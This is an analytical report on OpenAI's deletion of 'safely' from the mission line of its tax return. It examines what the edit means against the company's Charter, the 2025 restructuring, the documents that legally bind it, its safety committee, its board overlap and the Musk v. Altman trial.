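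A second theory was that OpenAI wanted to reassure investors who believe that safe AI makes less money. One reader called this a "vice signal". The theory is close to Ebrahim's reading and has the same weakness, which is that OpenAI put the signal in a charity's tax return, where few people saw it until a professor wrote about it. Large investors could also negotiate the terms they wanted directly, as those in the 2024 funding round had done.

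Other commenters thought the word had never meant much. One said that "safely" had always been about protecting the brand from embarrassing answers. Another said that technology companies use "safe" to win people over and later define it however they like, so the new mission was at least more honest. A third compared the edit to Google dropping its motto, "don't be evil", and was glad that OpenAI no longer had to pretend.

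These readers were at least as hostile to OpenAI as Ebrahim was, but their view undermines his argument. If the old wording did not affect what OpenAI did, removing it is not evidence that the company's priorities have changed. These readers would have to say that profit already came first in 2022, when OpenAI added the word.

A few people defended OpenAI or thought the subject trivial. One asked who would hold the company to the exact wording of its mission statement, and what it could gain by removing "safely" except a headline about the removal. That is a fair point against the idea that OpenAI planned the change carefully, although the company may not have expected anyone to notice.

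The most direct objection came from a reader who called the article rubbish because OpenAI's website still said it was building "safe and beneficial AGI". Someone replied that Ebrahim had acknowledged the website's language on safety, and that website text matters less than a mission statement in an official filing. The reply has some force because the filing, unlike a web page, is signed under penalty of perjury. But OpenAI was still promising safety in public, and leaving a word out of a brief description does not withdraw that promise.

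A smaller group focused more on OpenAI's actions than on the wording. One said the edit was to be expected after the company had dismantled its safety teams. Another thought OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to stop testing new models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people was a much clearer warning.

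## OpenAI's own account of its mission

No known OpenAI post or press statement responds to the February 2026 report. Ebrahim quoted nobody at the company about the edit. Gioino wrote that OpenAI had addressed the change when it announced the restructuring, but the passage she quoted comes from an older post about something else. The company may have thought a tax form too trivial to discuss, or its lawyers may have preferred silence while Musk was suing it over its mission.

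OpenAI has, however, written many documents about its mission. They show how the company connects the mission with safety, but they don't explain why the wording on the form changed.

### The Charter and the tax returns

In its Charter, OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". In the next sentence, it said it would try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. One of the four principles that follow is headed "Long-term safety". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, dated the Charter to April 2018 and found that it had not changed since at least March 2019.

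Under "Long-term safety", OpenAI promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to encourage other developers to use that research. It also worried that a late race to build AGI would leave no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. This pledge is probably OpenAI's most demanding safety promise, because keeping it could mean giving up the company's main business.

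OpenAI had a different mission before the short one. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy kept a copy of an early web page on which OpenAI said its mission was "to build safe AGI" and spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. The page is undated, but it is probably older than the Charter, because OpenAI had 60 full-time staff at the time, compared with around 100 in March 2019. If so, OpenAI had already moved "safe" out of its mission sentence once, in 2018. It had no investors to please then, although it wrote in the Charter that it expected to need "substantial resources".

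For years afterwards, OpenAI described its mission differently on its website and in its tax returns. In February 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* opened with the short version of the mission, while the returns for 2022 and 2023 used the long version, which included "safely". An old "About" page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, also used the short version, followed by a statement that the company was building "safe and beneficial AGI".

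An earlier version of the page on OpenAI's website about its structure gave the mission as building AGI "that is safe and benefits all of humanity". The current version, which describes the arrangements of October 2025, uses the short wording. The mission therefore lost an explicit mention of safety on the website as well as in the tax return, which supports the critics' case more than anything in the Charter does.

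The Charter never contained the clause "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its nearest equivalent is a statement that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", along with a promise to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit.

### The quotation in Fortune

Gioino cited a passage beginning "We rephrased our mission" as evidence that OpenAI had explained itself. The passage comes from a post of 27 December 2024 in which OpenAI argued for a new corporate structure. Altman signed the tax return with the new mission line almost eleven months later, so the passage can't be an explanation of that edit or a reply to Ebrahim. Taylor didn't mention any rewording when he announced the restructuring. He wrote that OpenAI remained a nonprofit dedicated to "that same mission".

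The passage is about 2019, when OpenAI set up the capped-profit company. It contrasts OpenAI's original goal of advancing "digital intelligence" with the mission OpenAI later adopted. According to the passage, the wording changed "to serve the same goal".

Fortune's mistake makes OpenAI appear to have admitted rewording its mission as part of the 2025 restructuring. Ebrahim and Gioino quoted the line about "the most important challenge of our time" to show that OpenAI still mentioned safety. That line comes from the same December 2024 post, so it doesn't show what the company thought after the edit.

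The post still shows that by the end of 2024 OpenAI regarded the short wording as having replaced the long one years earlier, which supports the theory that OpenAI later corrected an outdated form. But Altman had signed a return containing the long wording only six weeks before the post appeared, so either nobody compared the two or nobody minded the difference.

OpenAI's history of the wording is also a little too simple. OpenAI adopted the short mission in the 2018 Charter, a year before the date it gives. When it announced the capped-profit company in March 2019, it put "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI" in the same sentence as the mission. In the 2024 post, it split that sentence in two, presenting the first half as the mission and the second as how it had "planned to achieve it". The 2024 return includes only the first half.

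In 2019 OpenAI's leaders clearly thought that the short mission covered safety. Elsewhere in the March announcement, they summarized it as ensuring "the creation and adoption of safe and beneficial AGI". On the same day Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders and both members of its board, wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* that the task was to work out how to get AGI's benefits "and mitigate the risks".

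### Where safety appears in the statements of 2025 and 2026

A company can treat safety as a goal in itself, as a means to another goal, or as a constraint, which is a limit the company keeps to even when crossing it would do more good overall. In "safely benefits humanity", the word "safely" is most naturally read as a constraint, because it restricts how OpenAI may benefit humanity.

OpenAI published two more general statements in the months after Ebrahim's article. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles on 26 April, and OpenAI (2026) issued a public policy agenda on 3 June. The table compares them with the Charter and the restructuring documents.

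| Statement | Where safety appears | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter, 2018 | The sentence after the mission, and one of four principles | A means to the mission; stop-and-assist is a constraint |
| Taylor, announcement, October 2025 | A list of problems to work on, and the Foundation's funding plans | One goal among several |
| OpenAI, current structure page | The description of the Safety and Security Committee | A constraint, which the committee oversees |
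| Altman, principles, April 2026 | Inside the principles on empowerment and resilience | Mainly a constraint, partly a means |
| OpenAI, policy agenda, June 2026 | The first policy priority | A goal for governments, and a constraint on developers through law |

In the October 2025 announcement, Taylor listed "building safe and aligned systems" between making intelligence a tool for everyone and speeding up scientific discovery. He had been more specific seven weeks earlier in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025), where he promised that under the new company's governing documents "safety decisions must always be guided by this mission". This makes the mission the standard for judging safety, which Ebrahim later doubted would work.

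Altman's five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Safety had its own principle in 2018 but not in 2026. Under empowerment, Altman wrote that users should have very broad freedom, but that OpenAI must minimise harm, including "local harms" as well as catastrophes. He said OpenAI would be cautious when uncertain and relax its limits as evidence came in.

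Most of the passage on resilience is about preparing society for AI, for instance with defences against new pathogens. Altman added that OpenAI also needed "to make safe systems". He expected periods when developers and governments would have to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That is a real constraint, but he didn't say what would trigger it or who would decide. Under adaptability, he gave an example of a conflict between principles in which OpenAI might give up some empowerment for more resilience. This example favours safety, but he didn't exempt any principle from such trade-offs.

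In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, an article for the broadcaster Euronews, Desmarais (2026) compared OpenAI's new principles with its Charter. She noticed that the new principles lacked the stop-and-assist pledge and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. That conclusion goes too far, since Altman had not withdrawn the pledge and Willison checked the Charter the day after the new principles came out.

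The Charter also has some official backing. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the attorneys general required OpenAI Group to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out the mission. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this "one of the key concessions". Not For Private Gain had campaigned against the original restructuring plan, so it had no reason to make the result sound better than it was.

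Even so, Desmarais had found a gap. In the new document, Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's principles change, but he didn't mention the Charter or explain how the two sets of principles fit together. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI to confirm that it stood by the pledge and describe how it was preparing to carry it out.

The June policy agenda has the most detail on safety. OpenAI supported state laws that require developers to report on catastrophic risks and protect whistleblowers. It wanted Congress to require a federal centre to test the most capable models. For teenagers, it backed age checks, parental controls and independent audits. It also promised to make its technology "freely and safely accessible", using the word it had removed from its mission statement. However, the agenda is a document for lawmakers, and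 supporting a law is easier than obeying one. OpenAI also wanted a comprehensive federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks.

Five days later, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Built for broad benefit* (2026), a plan for the company. They wrote that powerful systems "must remain safe" and under human control, and stated the short mission in the next sentence. This is the clearest statement of safety as a constraint that OpenAI published in these months. Their three main goals were to build an automated AI researcher, accelerate the economy and give everyone a personal AGI. Safety isn't one of the three, but they wanted the automated researcher to stay "steerable" and help with alignment research.

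OpenAI continued to discuss safety after it changed the wording in its tax return, but safety has become less prominent in its general statements of principle since 2018. The one promise that takes effect under a stated condition appears only in the Charter.

### Whether benefit already implies safety

The best defence of the new mission line is that "benefits all of humanity" already includes safety. OpenAI hasn't used this argument to defend the edit, but it has made the general point. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* defines safety as enabling AI's positive effects "by mitigating the negative ones" and concludes that it is "thus core to our mission".

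A mission to benefit all of humanity arguably already requires safety, and the argument is strong for the worst dangers. An AGI that escaped human control and caused a catastrophe would not have benefited humanity. The word "all" makes the standard stricter, because a system that enriched most people and ruined the rest would not benefit everyone.

This defence is stronger because OpenAI's leaders explained in 2019 that the sentence covered risks as well as benefits. If someone then changed the tax return to match the Charter, that would explain the whole edit, including the loss of the financial clause, without any hidden motive. This is the most likely explanation, although OpenAI has never confirmed it.

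The reply is that a company can more easily trade away a duty that it leaves implicit. People often call something beneficial when it does more good than harm, and OpenAI's leaders have used this kind of reasoning. In a letter to employees that OpenAI published in May 2025, Altman wrote that people would not use AI only for good, but that the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude" (OpenAI, 2025). In its post on safety, OpenAI considered whether a model's risks might become "unacceptable even relative to benefits". A company that reasons this way can accept a harm if the benefit is large enough.

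Suppose a chatbot gives millions of people useful medical advice but makes a small number of suicidal users worse. If the mission is to benefit humanity safely, a manager has to ask whether the product is safe for those few, but without "safely" the manager can more easily weigh the harm to them against the benefit to millions. Almost no product benefits literally everyone, so people are likely to read the "all" in "all of humanity" loosely, even though the word should rule out this trade-off. The lawsuits that Ebrahim cited are about harms of this kind, so the cases he was most worried about are the ones where benefit least clearly implies safety.

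OpenAI's broad idea of benefit makes the problem worse. In the December 2024 post, it wrote that its first products had let it start delivering the "benefits" part of its mission without waiting for AGI. If getting AI to more people is part of the mission, delaying a release for safety also delays the mission. OpenAI would answer that releasing systems gradually helps it learn how to make them safe, as it has written that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". That may often be true, but it also gives the company a safety argument for doing what its business needs anyway. Altman and Pachocki acknowledged the pressure, writing that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape".

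Other companies have kept a word in their missions about how they will work. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group, quoted Google DeepMind's mission "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" beside Anthropic's similar wording. If benefit already implied care, "responsibly" would be as unnecessary as "safely". The comparison is little evidence of how the companies behave, since "responsibly" is vague and easy to write. But it shows that two of OpenAI's main rivals mention care explicitly, as OpenAI did when it added "safely" to the 2022 return.

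The reply also has a weakness, because OpenAI does state the duty explicitly in places. The next sentence of the Charter refers to "safe and beneficial AGI", and the long-term safety principle is a few lines below. Not For Private Gain argued that the Charter protects the mission from dilution for this reason. It expressed concern that readers of a recent OpenAI policy submission might think the company's main way of serving humanity was to make useful tools. It wrote that the stop-and-assist pledge shows the difference between building AGI and making sure that someone builds it safely.

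OpenAI can therefore fairly say that its tax return now matches the Charter only if it still accepts the rest of the Charter. Its 2026 principles do not make clear whether it does. If they have replaced the Charter in practice, the company has kept the short mission and dropped the safety principle that originally went with it.

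## Whether the deletion changed any legal duty

OpenAI gave up no legal duty when it took "safely" out of its tax return. The charity's certificate of incorporation had stated its purpose without that word since April 2020, more than five years before Altman signed the new return. The restructuring did change OpenAI's duties. It narrowed the kinds of decision in which the company must put its mission ahead of profit, and it replaced a structure in which at least one company agreement had described the mission as "safe" AGI.

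### Which documents bind OpenAI

A company or charity comes into existence by filing a certificate of incorporation with a state. The Foundation and OpenAI Group each have one in Delaware, and these certificates have more legal force than anything else OpenAI has written about its mission. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), legal scholars, former OpenAI employees and others cited Oberly v. Kirby, a 1991 Delaware case. The court held that an action threatening a charity's stated goals would be outside the charity's powers.

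OpenAI signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained nearly the same terms in a separate statement. Under the California memorandum, the Superior Court in San Francisco resolves any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

Delaware's public benefit corporation statute technically outranks anything OpenAI writes or signs. But it requires little beyond balancing interests, and a company can adopt a stricter rule in its certificate of incorporation. In practice, the statute covers what the certificate does not address.

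The OpenAI Charter's legal force is less clear. Under Jennings's terms, OpenAI Group uses the Charter's principles to carry out the mission, while Bonta's terms require it to publish the Charter as a description of those principles. Not For Private Gain concluded that the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project would legally bind OpenAI Group only if its certificate included that promise, which it does not. By the same reasoning, OpenAI Group is not legally bound by the Charter's commitment to long-term safety research, which the certificate also omits.

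OpenAI uses the mission line on its tax return to describe the charity to the IRS. Altman signed the return under penalty of perjury, but doing so could not amend the certificate of incorporation. Neither the old mission line nor the new one is a contract with anyone.

### The purpose clauses

The charity's original certificate, from December 2015, did not mention safety. A copy is attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which OpenAI sent to California's registry of charities. The legal purpose stated in the certificate was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public, and to make it open source "when applicable". But on the form's first pages, OpenAI described its work in the long wording used in its early tax returns, which included the wish to help the world build "safe AI technology".

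OpenAI rewrote the clause in April 2020. The new text, which the San Francisco Foundation's petition quotes, made it the charity's specific purpose "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by doing or funding AI research. Under the next sentence, the charity "may also" support efforts "to safely develop and distribute such technology", as well as research on safety policy.

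The certificate includes the word "safely", but in a sentence that permits safety work without requiring it. Directors who ignored safety would not breach that sentence, though they might breach the one before it if their neglect led to AGI harming people.

The 2020 clause also helps to explain the tax returns. OpenAI's directors had put the short wording into the certificate, the charity's most important legal document, years before it appeared in the returns' mission line. That makes it more likely that the 2025 change was a correction to the form. But the long text was not simply a leftover, because OpenAI revised it in the returns for 2021 and 2022, after the certificate had the short wording, and added "safely" in the second revision. A charity's mission statement can be longer than its legal purpose, and OpenAI may have wanted a longer one for a while.

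As far as public documents show, the restructuring did not change the clause. Under the memorandum, the charity would keep its mission "as currently codified" in its certificate, and OpenAI Group would have the same mission. Schedule O of the 2024 return records only a name change. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since the restructuring.

The public benefit stated in OpenAI Group's certificate is the same mission. Ebrahim is therefore right that neither organisation's mission explicitly mentions safety, if "mission" means only the sentence about AGI and humanity. If it means the whole purpose clause, the Foundation's mission does mention safety, though weakly. Jennings's office seems to have read it the second way. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), it described the mission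 as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". That reading carries some weight because in Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who here are all of humanity.

OpenAI could have settled the matter by defining its terms. *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, an article in Tech Policy Press, urged OpenAI to use the new company's certificate to explain what makes AGI safe and what it means for AGI to benefit everyone. The shortened mission statement includes neither definition.

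### How the old wording could still matter in court

The mission line might affect a legal case in one way, by influencing how a court interprets the charity's purpose. Not For Private Gain explained in the notes to its letter that courts interpret a charity's purpose much as they interpret a contract. Delaware judges keep to the plain meaning unless the words are ambiguous. California judges also consider outside evidence if it supports a meaning the words could reasonably have.

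"Benefits all of humanity" is vague enough that lawyers could argue over whether it includes safety. OpenAI's returns for 2022 and 2023 would support the view that it does, because in them OpenAI told a government agency that its AI should benefit humanity "safely". Altman's written testimony to the US Senate in May 2023 could also support that view, because he said that the directors' duty was to further the mission of "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial".

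Even on this generous view, the deletion has little legal effect, because the 2024 return does not cancel this evidence. OpenAI's lawyers could cite the return to argue that the charity no longer describes itself that way, but a court asking what the words meant in 2020 would have little reason to give much weight to a tax form filed in 2025.

### What the restructuring changed

Before October 2025, the agreements that governed OpenAI's for-profit companies obliged it to put its mission first. A notice on the cover of one of these, the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), states that the company exists to advance the mission of ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". The duty to that mission and to the Charter took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and the notice warns that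 the company might never make one.

This text is much stronger than the mission line because it had the word "safe" in the mission, ranked the mission above profit, and investors had to accept it. It is the first place to look for a legal commitment to safety that OpenAI has since weakened.

Not For Private Gain warned in May 2025 that directors of the new public benefit corporation would have no primary duty to the mission unless its certificate changed their default obligations. OpenAI Group's certificate does change them, but only for safety and security. On other matters, directors must still balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others the company affects. OpenAI presents this as an advantage, saying on its website that the mission and commercial success will "advance together".

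The stricter rule covers only safety decisions, and OpenAI has not published its view of which decisions those are. Stopping the release of a dangerous model is clearly one. Lobbying against a safety law might not be, and Not For Private Gain regretted that the memorandum did not extend the stricter rule to lobbying. In its 2026 update, the group also asked whether the Safety and Security Committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

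The charity also lost its claim on AGI. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. Under the new structure, the Foundation has no special right to govern AGI beyond its powers over safety decisions and the choice of directors.

Ebrahim considers it a governance failure that the attorneys general let OpenAI abandon its mission of safety, and he notes that Bonta gave no sign of knowing about the deleted word. Bonta could hardly have known about it, because his office's agreement with OpenAI is dated 27 October 2025, three weeks before Altman signed the tax return that omitted it. The criticism applies better to the terms that the attorneys general did see and accept, especially the one that ended the mission's priority over profit in most business decisions.

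### The safety terms of the memorandum

Four terms in the memorandum do most of the work of protecting safety. The Delaware statement has close equivalents of all of them.

| Term | Main legal basis | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The memorandum, and a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group | The Foundation; the attorneys general |
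| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | OpenAI Group's certificate | Shareholders, including the Foundation; the attorneys general, through their agreements |
| The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors | The Foundation's special Class N shares | The Foundation; the attorneys general, if its directors neglect their duty |
| The committee's chair and one other director serve only the Foundation | The memorandum | The attorneys general |

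The last column doesn't include members of the public. Someone harmed by ChatGPT can sue over the product but can't use the memorandum to make OpenAI follow its mission, because the memorandum applies only to the parties that signed it. Under Delaware's statute, the directors of a public benefit corporation also owe no enforceable duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Shareholders can sue the directors, but they will usually be more interested in profit.

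The committee has broad formal powers. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and it can demand changes or stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow that release. OpenAI Group also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. Neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority is public, so outsiders can't tell exactly which actions need the committee's approval.

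Some evidence suggests that the committee uses this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. He was under oath, but he was describing his own committee, and the extracts from the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain don't identify the models or their problems.

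The second term, the mission-only rule, forbids directors to consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide a safety or security question. Ordinary companies have no such legal constraint. The rule is hard to enforce because a director who wants to release a model for commercial reasons can say that an early release benefits humanity, and OpenAI's broad idea of benefit makes that argument easy. Not For Private Gain therefore wanted the attorneys general to require a written record of the committee's reasoning at the time of each important decision.

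The strongest legal version of Ebrahim's complaint is that such a director would have slightly more to explain if the mission still included the word "safely". But the rule applies only when directors are already dealing with a question of safety or security, so they can't easily claim that safety is irrelevant.

The attorneys general have several ways to check on OpenAI. Senior staff of OpenAI Group must be available to meet the office of California Attorney General Bonta every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in OpenAI Group's mission or to a change of control, and he can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The notice period gives him time to go to court but does not let him veto the proposal.

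His office announced in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI over a serious safety incident that summer.

### Owning shares and choosing directors

Only OpenAI Group's Class N shares, which the Foundation holds, carry the power to appoint directors. The ordinary shares determine who gets the money. Ebrahim's claim that a 26 percent stake means giving up nearly three-quarters of control would be a reasonable shorthand for an ordinary company, where shareholders elect the directors and usually have one vote per share, but it doesn't fit OpenAI Group.

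The percentage of the business that the charity owns is a poor measure of its control. Under the old structure, it had full control, though reports in 2023 put its stake at only around 2 percent. The restructuring made that stake about thirteen times larger, but it did not increase the charity's power in proportion.

The Foundation can also remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, which cites OpenAI Group's certificate, the shareholders can remove a director too, by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

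Removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have been hard at the time of the restructuring. Microsoft held 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. If each share carried one vote, removal would have required about nine-tenths of the shares outside the Foundation, so it could not have succeeded without Microsoft. Even then, the Foundation would have chosen the replacement. But new investment can shrink the Foundation's percentage, and a director who knows that investors have this power may be more careful not to upset them.

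The Foundation has other protections that don't depend on the size of its stake. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell most of the business or create new shares that vote on directors. These protections last only while the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, which its board is free to give up. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers would remain after a stock market listing, reportedly planned for 2027 or sooner.

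Ebrahim is right that the charity lost control, though his arithmetic is wrong. The charity used to control the management of the whole business. Now it chooses the directors, has a say over certain major transactions and can block decisions on safety and security, while OpenAI Group's board runs everything else. Not For Private Gain called this "a significant downgrade" but far better than the first plan.

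The shares may also affect safety through the Foundation's financial interests. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the Foundation's right to extra shares after a tenfold price rise would make it favour speed when caution would be better for the public, and that the committee's judgement might suffer. The old structure had a milder version of this problem, because the charity would have received all profits above the cap.

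### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation can control OpenAI Group only if its directors are willing to overrule the company. Most of them also sit on the company's board, so they would be overruling themselves. Ebrahim pointed this out when Kolter was the only Foundation director not on both boards. In July 2026, OpenAI added two finance chief executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Their companies are notable OpenAI customers.

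Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026. He serves only on that board, and his appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline for finding a second director who would do so.

It is not quite certain that he satisfies the California version of the requirement. In the memorandum, OpenAI promised that "at least one current [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means those who were directors in October 2025, a newcomer does not count, and OpenAI should have moved one of those directors off OpenAI Group's board. The Delaware version omits the word "current" and requires two directors who are not on both boards. Both versions were presumably meant to ensure two independent voices, and even OpenAI's critics have treated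 the condition as met.

Christiano's expertise is a gain because few company directors understand the technical problem as well as he does. But the Foundation's board now has 11 members, and nine of them also govern OpenAI Group. Christiano and Kolter would have to persuade at least four of those nine to win a full board vote. They can have more influence through the committee, although the memorandum requires only the committee's chair to stay off OpenAI Group's board.

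Directors who sit on both boards must be loyal to the mission and the public when they act for the Foundation, but must balance both against shareholders' interests when they act for OpenAI Group, except on safety and security. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on when each duty applies. Training might help a conscientious director who is confused, but it can't do much about one who prefers the company's interests.

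Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported the same worry at the time of the restructuring. OpenAI did not respond when the newsroom CalMatters asked what would keep the Foundation independent.

The overlap also affects whom the power to appoint directors protects, since the same rule can help the public or entrench the board. If most of the Foundation's directors care mainly about the company, this power protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft more than it protects the public from the company. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk.

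Directors' outside interests add to the problem. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the memorandum, used documents from Musk's lawsuit. It found that OpenAI had signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the agreement, while Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares in the company. Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion. A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides who qualifies.

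The events of November 2023 are another reason to doubt the effectiveness of formal powers. The charity's board controlled the entire business at the time and could dismiss its chief executive. It dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Under pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's staff, the company soon reinstated him, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. As the San Francisco Foundation's petition argues, the board had the legal right to dismiss him but could not make its decision last. The OpenAI Foundation's powers are narrower today, and the company it would have to defy is much larger.

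### Musk v. Altman

Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, filed his federal lawsuit over the mission in August 2024. That was 15 months before Altman signed the return without "safely", so the deletion can't have been among Musk's original reasons for suing. The case went to trial in April and May 2026.

OpenAI's defence was that its mission had never changed. In their formal answer to Musk's complaint, in April 2025, the defendants said that OpenAI "has had one mission" since its founding, and gave the short version of that mission. This is literally wrong, because the 2015 certificate stated a different purpose and did not mention AGI, but it is easier to defend as a claim about what the founders were aiming for. In a letter to Bonta that May, OpenAI (2025) said that its critics' legal arguments, some of which overlapped with Musk's, "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

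This defence suggests another possible motive for editing the tax return. OpenAI was telling a court that it had always had the same mission, while its latest return stated a different one that included "safely" and the financial clause. A careful lawyer would have wanted the two statements to match. Nobody has produced evidence that this was the motive, but it fits the dates at least as well as the theory that OpenAI was signalling to investors.

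David Schizer, a law professor at Columbia University, gave paid expert testimony on safety and on how nonprofits normally behave. Such evidence can help show whether a charity has departed from usual practice, but not what OpenAI's directors intended. Because one side paid for the testimony, it deserves less weight than a neutral expert's.

Taylor's testimony reveals more about how OpenAI's leaders see the Foundation. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he replied that the public benefit corporation "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objected that this left out the Foundation's duty to oversee the company. Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been thinking of the committee. Still, he chairs both boards, and the Foundation had hired people to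 make grants, but there was no public sign that it had staff to help with oversight.

The verdict was based on the time limits for suing, so it did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Neither OpenAI nor its critics can fairly cite the case as proof of their position on that question. On appeal, Musk would have to overcome the timing problem before any court could decide it.

The trial did not test the meaning of "safely" either. None of the testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain or the *OpenAI Report Card* concerns the mission statement.

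### Two assessments a year after the agreement

By November 2026, OpenAI had worked under the memorandum for a year, and two groups of critics had assessed the results. One assessment, the *OpenAI Report Card*, grades the company on its obligations under the law and the memorandum. Its writers had already told Bonta in May that the board structure lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". They do not claim to be neutral, and their introduction says it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit.

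They found that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". This is fair, because OpenAI appointed a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, as it had promised, but left nine of the 11 directors on both boards.

Their finding on safety is less reliable. They say OpenAI removed safety from the nonprofit's mission as part of the restructuring, citing Fortune (2026), which had misread the filings. OpenAI removed the word "safely" from a tax return, but the purpose in the charity's certificate stayed the same. They also say the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly. The actual term is looser and requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation the people and services it reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation's directors can therefore fix a staff shortage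 on the committee, and they share the blame if they don't.

In a report for AI Now published on 19 November, Lévesque, an assistant professor of law at Queen's University in Canada, asked more broadly whether a company's legal structure affects what it does. She compared OpenAI with companies that are structured differently. Google's parent, Alphabet, is a traditional corporation, while Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a separate trust meant to protect its long-term purpose.

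She concluded that they all "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve conflicts in favour of their financial interests. The cost of training and running AI leaves them dependent on investors, regardless of the terms of their certificates. She is sceptical of the whole industry, while the *OpenAI Report Card* focuses on one company's promises.

Her conclusion weakens both sides of the argument over "safely". If she is right, OpenAI can't reassure the public just by pointing to its unusual structure. But restoring the word to OpenAI's mission would probably not change much either, because Google DeepMind and Anthropic have kept "responsibly" in their missions and, on her account, still give in to the same pressure.

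Lévesque chose a line from the Charter to represent OpenAI's mission, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act loyally for someone else. The Foundation's directors owe the public this duty, and the attorneys general can enforce it, but OpenAI Group's directors, who run the business, do not owe it to the public.

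## What research says about inferring conduct from mission statements

Deleting "safely" did not change any legal duty, but it could be a clue to what OpenAI's leaders wanted. How much it reveals depends on how closely organisations follow their stated purposes. Most of the research is about large companies and has found only a weak connection. A few studies of nonprofits are more relevant because they use the same Form 990 entry that OpenAI edited.

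### Stated values and company behaviour

For about twenty years, management researchers mainly asked whether companies with mission statements do better financially. Some studies found significant benefits, while others found no relationship or a small negative one. *Looking for the value of mission statements* (Desmidt, Prinzie and Decramer, 2011) reviewed these studies and pooled their results.

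In *The Value of Corporate Culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) examined the websites of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and found that 85 percent had a section on corporate culture. Innovation was the most common value, at 80 percent, followed by integrity and respect at about 70 percent. These advertised values were not correlated with profitability. But the researchers also used surveys from 2007 to 2011 that asked employees whether managers' actions matched their words, and companies whose employees trusted their managers performed better. Almost every company can claim integrity on a website, so an outsider can learn very little from the claim.

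Guiso and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies were less able to sustain a culture of integrity. This finding gives some support to Ebrahim's worry about a stock market listing, but not to his reading of the tax return.

Profit is a poor measure of whether a company keeps a promise about safety, since a careless company may be very profitable. Research on the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, is more relevant because some of it measures conduct. In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement committing their companies to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Since 1997 the association had held that corporations exist principally to serve shareholders.

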